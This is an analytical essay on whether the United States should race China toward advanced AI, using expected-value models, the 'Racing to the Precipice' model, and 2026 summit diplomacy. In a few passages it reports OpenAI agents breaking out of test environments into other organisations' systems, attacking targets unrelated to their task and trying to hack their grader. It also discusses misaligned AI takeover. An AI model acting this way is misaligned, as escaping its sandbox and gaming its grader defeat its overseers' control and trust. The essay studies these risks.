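In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a forum post from October 2025, Oscar Delaney considers a future after the AI transition with trillions of people or digital minds. He expects average welfare under the CCP to be fairly high, but favors an American lead because the best futures need moral change. Over recent centuries, societies have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he thinks most of this change began in the West. He argues that open societies take strange new ideas more seriously, so they have a better chance of finding the errors in today's values. In his view, the loss from an ideology that never changed could be astronomical even if everyone under it lived comfortably.

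There is some historical support for this, though Delaney calls much of it his impression. His best evidence is Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal, and in 2019 became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. This suggests that the party's rule explains the difference better than Chinese culture does. As a partial counterexample, he notes that the Soviet Union brought women into paid work earlier than the West did. The claim about trillions of future lives is speculative, as is the idea that people would keep revising their values once AI did most of the thinking.

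The worldview of China's leaders has changed several times in a century, so a commenter objected that Delaney treats the CCP's present values as fixed. But the biggest change came after Mao died and his allies lost power, and lock-in would remove that kind of opportunity for change.

In another reply, a commenter suggested that moral views Delaney would dislike, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, are more common in the West. Researchers then reported an online survey in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. The survey is weak evidence for either side because the difference is small and answers to such abstract questions are unreliable.

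### Three replies

Delaney suggests that China's leaders would have less reason to police speech if everyone knew that rebellion was hopeless. He is not confident, because entrenched autocracies have rarely loosened control. Xinjiang is a small test of the idea, and Beijing kept the surveillance there after reporting that terrorist attacks had ended. China's leaders may believe that the surveillance stopped the attacks, but that belief would give them a reason never to relax it.

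Western government might not survive advanced AI either. One commenter expected wealth and power to concentrate wherever the transition began, and feared that Western groups would break away into self-governing, AI-run enclaves or space colonies. The recent weakening of American institutions makes the general worry credible, but the enclaves and colonies are speculative. Another commenter thought a nominally communist party would be more likely to share the wealth from AI. Delaney answered that a state may neglect people it no longer needs as workers unless they keep political power, which requires democracy. Oil states give his worry some support, since many governments funded by oil instead of taxes are autocracies, although several Gulf monarchies have paid their citizens generously.

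A regime obsessed with control might also be better at keeping control of AI. The CCP has broken up or weakened organisations that threatened it much less than a rogue AI would, and it can order every laboratory in the country to stop. A commenter on Delaney's post recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had met a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously.

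So far, however, the party has focused its controls on speech. The test questions for Chinese chatbots cover politics far more closely than weapons, and few Chinese labs publish safety evaluations. Bad news is also slow to reach senior officials in such a system. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese engineer who noticed a model deceiving its testers would know that Li had been reprimanded for his warning. An American engineer could go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, though neither has the power to switch a model off.

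## What the evidence implies for a strategy of racing

Even if an American lead would be better than a Chinese one, and would stay better, the United States should not necessarily race. Hurrying makes accidents more likely, so a government has to weigh a better chance of leading against a greater chance of disaster. A simple model shows how much better an American lead would have to be than a Chinese one to justify the added risk.

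### When racing pays

In the model, AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, with probability c. A catastrophe has a value of 0 whichever state was ahead. If there is no catastrophe, the democracy leads with probability p and the autocracy with probability 1 − p. The outcome is worth Vd if the democracy leads and Va if the autocracy does, so the value gap is D = Vd − Va.

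Without racing, the expected value is:

E = (1 − c) × (p·Vd + (1 − p)·Va)

Since Vd = Va + D, this simplifies to:

E = (1 − c)(Va + p·D)

Racing raises p by Δp and raises c by Δc, to c′. The expected value becomes:

E′ = (1 − c′)(Va + p·D + Δp·D)

Subtracting E from E′, and using the fact that (1 − c′) − (1 − c) = −Δc, gives:

E′ − E = (1 − c′)·Δp·D − Δc·(Va + p·D)

Racing therefore pays only if:

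(1 − c′)·Δp·D > Δc·(Va + p·D)

The left side is the benefit of racing. It equals the extra chance of a democratic lead multiplied by the value gap, and it counts only if no catastrophe happens. The right side is the expected loss, which equals the extra chance of catastrophe multiplied by the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy. That includes the value of a world led by the autocracy, which people tend to forget when they compare only a good winner with a bad one.

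### Two examples

Suppose that racing raises the democracy's chance of leading from 0.70 to 0.85 and the chance of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.15. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure them, but some people in the industry believe the chance of catastrophe is not far from 10%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (quoted in Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

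| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the democracy leads (Vd) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Value if the autocracy leads (Va) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Value gap (D) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Benefit of racing | 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.0765 | 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.0255 |
| Cost of racing | 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.041 | 0.05 × 0.74 = 0.037 |
| Does racing pay? | Yes | No |

Racing does about the same harm in both cases, but its benefit is three times as large when the difference in value between a democratic and an autocratic lead is three times as large. With these probabilities, racing is worthwhile only if a democratic lead is at least 54% more valuable than an autocratic one.

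Whether it matters who wins therefore depends on whose outcomes count. How governments use AI suggests a large gap in outcomes for people who would live under either government and a much smaller one for everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish the claim that racing is in a country's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. For someone who cares equally about people everywhere, the moral claim holds only if an American win would be much better for the whole world. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a critic of Amodei who says that a country can be authoritarian at home without threatening anyone else. However, China's conduct abroad has not been harmless.

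Racing can also make the democracy worse. Suppose it leads the government to develop AI in secret, weaken oversight, or give a few officials control of very powerful systems. If this lowers Vd from 1 to 0.95, a loss equal to one-twelfth of the value gap, the expected value of racing falls to 0.7374. That is slightly below the 0.738 from not racing, so the large-gap result reverses.

Advocates of racing can reply that the model treats both leaders as equally likely to cause a catastrophe. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicts that projects associated with the CCP will run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. If the danger were 10% under an American lead and 20% under a Chinese one, and racing added five points to both, racing would lose by only 0.0025 in the small-gap case, instead of 0.0115. If the danger under a Chinese lead were 25%, racing would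 be just about worthwhile. Chinese labs publish little about safety testing, but OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems in 2026, so the difference in danger may be smaller than Amodei suggests.

### If a rival's victory would be worse than catastrophe

Some people consider a permanent, worldwide dictatorship worse than extinction, which makes Va negative in the model. If Va is −0.2 and Vd is 1, the benefit of racing is 0.153 and the harm is 0.032. Racing would still be the better choice if it raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to almost 30%. If Va were −1, it would be the better choice even if the chance rose to almost 49%.

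If Va fell below about −2.3, the expected value of the future without racing would be negative, and the model would imply that catastrophe is desirable in itself. Most people would take that as a reason to doubt their estimate of Va.

A negative Va means that the typical life in such a world would be worse than no life at all. Life in a Xinjiang camp might be that bad, but the lives of most of China's 1.4 billion people are not. Even Delaney, who prefers an American lead, expected welfare under a dominant CCP to be fairly high. AI could make a future dictatorship far worse than today's China, but a small chance of that does not make Va negative. If there were a 5% chance of an outcome worth −1 and a 95% chance of one worth 0.5, Va would be 0.425.

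### How enmity erodes safety

So far the model has treated the danger of racing as a given number. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explain where that danger comes from. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI:

1. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
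2. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.
4. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e.

The term e is enmity, the value gap as a share of the value of winning, or D / Vd. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is 0.6 in the large-gap example and 0.25 in the small-gap one.

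Suppose that there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by L. The trailing team can still win if it cuts its own safety to just below s − L. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − L, so winning is worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will cut its safety whenever s − L is greater than s(1 − e), which means whenever s is greater than L / e. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its own safety at or below:

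s = L / e

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 if enmity is 0.25, but only 0.33 if enmity is 0.6, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 67%. The model is too crude for these figures to be forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. When each side fears the other's victory more, the trailing side will take more risk to prevent it, and the leader can take less care.

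A larger value gap, D, therefore makes leading more valuable, but if both sides see a large gap, it also raises the chance of catastrophe. This second effect depends on how large Americans and Chinese people believe the gap is, even if they are wrong.

There is some evidence of enmity on the Chinese side. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality. He works on it anyway because he thinks other companies would build it without him: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He also writes that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu does not speak for Beijing, but DeepSeek is one of China's leading labs.

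The same formula supports the best argument for seeking a lead, which is that a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Anthropic makes this argument when it asks Washington to tighten export controls, and it also expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to help in safety talks with Chinese experts. But the controls may increase enmity as well as the lead, and if both doubled, the leader could be no more careful than before.

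Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team has less reason to cut safety by exactly enough to win if it does not know how close its rival is.

### War, loss of control and concentrated power

Three papers argue against racing while accepting much of what its advocates believe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that this assumption, which motivates the race, also makes racing self-defeating.

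One danger of racing is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival. China might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. But the case for racing assumes that China understands the stakes, a project of that size is unlikely to stay secret, and the United States might lose a race that China thinks it can win.

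*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two countries might misjudge their strength and each go to war expecting to win. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack first, but the United States would also have less reason to race. An advocate of racing could add that American restraint would not remove the danger of war, because Washington might then be tempted to attack a Chinese project.

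Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew very quickly, since otherwise rivals would catch up. But people are also most likely to lose control of it during rapid growth, and competition would push developers to proceed before they had adequate safeguards.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five routes to catastrophe:

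- misaligned AI takes over
- a person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI
- a series of smaller disruptions causes society to collapse
- people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back

Because these risks rest on different assumptions, someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If racing added an independent 1% chance of each to an existing 10% danger, the total would rise by between four and five percentage points, close to the increase in the examples above.

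The strongest argument against slowing down is that safety research needs capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that slower AI progress might also slow alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because researchers learn most from advanced systems and can use them as assistants. They also grant that earlier AI could mean earlier cures for diseases. These were good objections to a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Amodei thinks this has changed. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

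The third danger *The Manhattan Trap* describes is concentrated power. Even if people kept control of superintelligence, those in charge of it would have unprecedented power over their own country, and a race would require them to build it quickly and secretly. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to protect. The risk of AI-enabled coups makes this plausible, though "probably" is stronger than the evidence allows. Advocates of racing can fairly answer that power in China is already concentrated, so the comparison still favours the United States. But in the model, racing stops being worthwhile long before an American win becomes as bad as a Chinese one.

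Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win the race, and it may not be the United States. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it into doing so. Those who favour a lead can reply that China might change course at any time and that Chinese companies are already close behind. Leavy, who favours a lead, endorses Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, but his argument does not depend on superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing is much less frightening if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, since the losers could still catch up.

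### A longer or shorter lead

Few policies alone decide who leads. A chip rule or a safety test is more likely to lengthen or shorten an American lead by a few months. Such small changes justify only small increases in danger. Suppose a policy raises the democracy's chance of leading by three percentage points, from 0.70 to 0.73. In the large-gap case, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than about 1.9 points. In the small-gap case, the limit is about 0.7 points.

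The starting position matters as well:

| Democracy's chance of leading | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.30 to 0.60 | Racing pays (0.153 against 0.029) | Racing pays (0.051 against 0.033) |
| Rises from 0.70 to 0.85 | Racing pays (0.0765 against 0.041) | Racing does not pay (0.0255 against 0.037) |
| Rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | Racing does not pay (0.0255 against 0.047) | Racing does not pay (0.0085 against 0.039) |

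In each row, racing is assumed to raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.15. Even a small value gap would justify racing if the United States were about to lose and could change that by racing, but a large gap would not justify it if the country were already comfortably ahead.

Estimates of the American lead differ because people measure different things. The Asia Society's estimate of two to three months compares the best models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a Forethought analysis, compares computing power instead and finds that the United States has about nine times as much for AI as China. More computing power lets companies run more experiments and more AI workers. A leading American lab with 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. American companies could therefore use part of that advantage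 for safety and still keep up.

Routine safety rules would reduce the American lead even less. Astral Codex Ten starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for such rules to eliminate that lead.

America's advantage in computing power could shrink. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. A lead also means little if China can steal the weights of American models, and American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security.

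### How the winner's values would spread

The value gap also depends on how the leading country's values would reach other countries, which could happen in at least three ways. That country could impose its rules by force if it had overwhelming military power. It could sell AI products that have its rules built in. Or other governments could copy its institutions because they admire its success.

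Racing matters most for military force, where being first could be decisive. If the main fear is that a rival will gain a military lead, the United States and its allies also need defences, since a country that can protect itself does not have to be first at everything. Bauschard argues that drones depend on factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers as well as on good models.

For products, price and availability matter more than having the best model. Foreign developers adopted Alibaba's Qwen models although American companies had stronger ones. To compete with Chinese models, a democracy could publish more open models or help other countries retrain Chinese ones properly. Neither would require racing to superintelligence. Publishing weights would, however, also help the Chinese army and other hostile users.

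Whether a country's values spread by example depends on how it behaves. Other governments are unlikely to admire American checks on power if Washington weakens those checks to move faster on AI. Racing could then strengthen the American military while making the country's political system less attractive.

### All-out racing

All-out racing means removing whatever slows American AI down, including safety rules, while trying to slow China down. It is close to the Trump administration's declared policy. The case for it is strongest if China is about to take the lead, the value gap is large and permanent, and AI gives the winner power over everyone else. If any of these conditions fails, the advantage of racing shrinks or disappears.

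Racing may also be slower than it looks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. If haste causes enough setbacks, racing increases the danger without improving the chance of leading.

### Slowing by the size of the lead

In September 2026, Amodei proposed an alternative to racing and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, had attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

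His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access that employees have, so that they could check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has already committed to this. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

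As Bauschard explains Amodei's position, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the CCP, because otherwise those projects could overtake them. In the model, slowing down within this limit lowers c until doing so would lower p, which makes it better than all-out racing unless the value gap is very large.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, a lead of two or three months would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, so the plan depends on lengthening the lead through chip controls or on counting American computing power as part of it. Second, the rule allows the least caution when the race is closest. If China drew level, democracies could not slow down at all, and that is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the least safety.

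Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the race, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning at the time. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that the United States might be able to slow down alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks this large need a body with authority beyond any one coalition, and calls for a United Nations process on verification. That would be fairer to countries outside the coalition, but it is unlikely to happen soon because the United States has opposed most recent UN resolutions on military AI.

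### Agreement with China

An agreement could lower the danger without requiring either side to trust the other's values. Whether the two sides can reach one depends on how each government ranks the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, a country gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does.

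Katzke and Futerman think the situation is really a trust dilemma, in which each country would most like both to hold back, because even racing alone risks war and loss of control. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone 3, and let q be the chance that the other side holds back. Then:

- holding back is worth 4q
- racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Holding back is a state's better choice if q, the probability that the other side also holds back, is above two-thirds. Verification can turn a race into an agreement by raising each side's confidence that the other will hold back. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, racing would be better however confident each side was.

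Which description is right depends partly on the value gap. A government that thinks the gap is huge will prefer racing alone to both sides holding back, and one that thinks it is small will not.

Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is harder to believe now than in 2024, because the strongest systems now come from companies that use the same data centres to serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous training from routine work. They would also have to check limits without revealing exactly how capable each side is, since *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that knowing each other's capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

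Actual diplomacy has achieved much less than this, although it advanced quickly in the autumn of 2026. Xi visited the White House in late September, and both governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the new working groups important.

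*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. A party that wants control over everything can easily endorse human control of AI, so Xi's statement alone is weak evidence of how carefully Chinese labs work.

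The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, though Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just beforehand, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that becomes a written commitment, it will go well beyond the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. But much would depend on what "involved" means, since a person was also involved in approving Lavender's targets.

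In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government has announced a limit on training or a way to inspect the other's labs. The incident channel could still stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and it does not weaken either side's position in the race. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

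### Stronger checks at home

A democracy can also widen the value gap by improving itself. Raising Vd by x adds (1 − c)·p·x to the expected value. In the large-gap case, raising Vd by 0.05 adds 0.0315, nearly as much as the 0.0355 gained from racing, without increasing the risk of catastrophe.

Congress could limit surveillance and autonomous weapons by law, and auditors could check government models for hidden loyalties. Agencies could publish their error rates and tell people when software has flagged them. Rules that protect foreigners, such as stricter verification of military targets, would probably raise Vd the most for the largest number of people.

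Some of these measures would slow the government down. In the large-gap case, though, a 0.05 improvement in Vd would still be worthwhile unless it cut the democracy's chance of leading by more than about five percentage points. Better checks also make an American lead more valuable, so people who want the United States to win have as much reason to support them as people who want it to slow down.

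The table compares the strategies using invented effects for each. Steady development is the baseline, with p at 0.70 and c at 0.10.

| Strategy | Assumed effect | Expected value, large gap | Expected value, small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady development | None | 0.738 | 0.666 |
| All-out racing | p rises to 0.85, c rises to 0.15 | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| Slowing by the size of the lead | c falls to 0.07 | 0.763 | 0.688 |
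| Agreement with China | p falls to 0.65, c falls to 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.694 |
| Stronger checks at home | Vd rises by 0.05 | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Slowing and stronger checks together | c falls to 0.07, Vd rises by 0.05 | 0.795 | 0.721 |

On these numbers, racing is the best single strategy if the gap is large and the worst if it is small. Combining a slowdown with stronger checks beats racing in both cases. Different assumptions would change the order, and someone who thinks China is about to overtake the United States should assume a much larger benefit from racing. But the other strategies can be combined, while racing conflicts with most of them because it gives up the time that evaluators, inspectors and legislators need.
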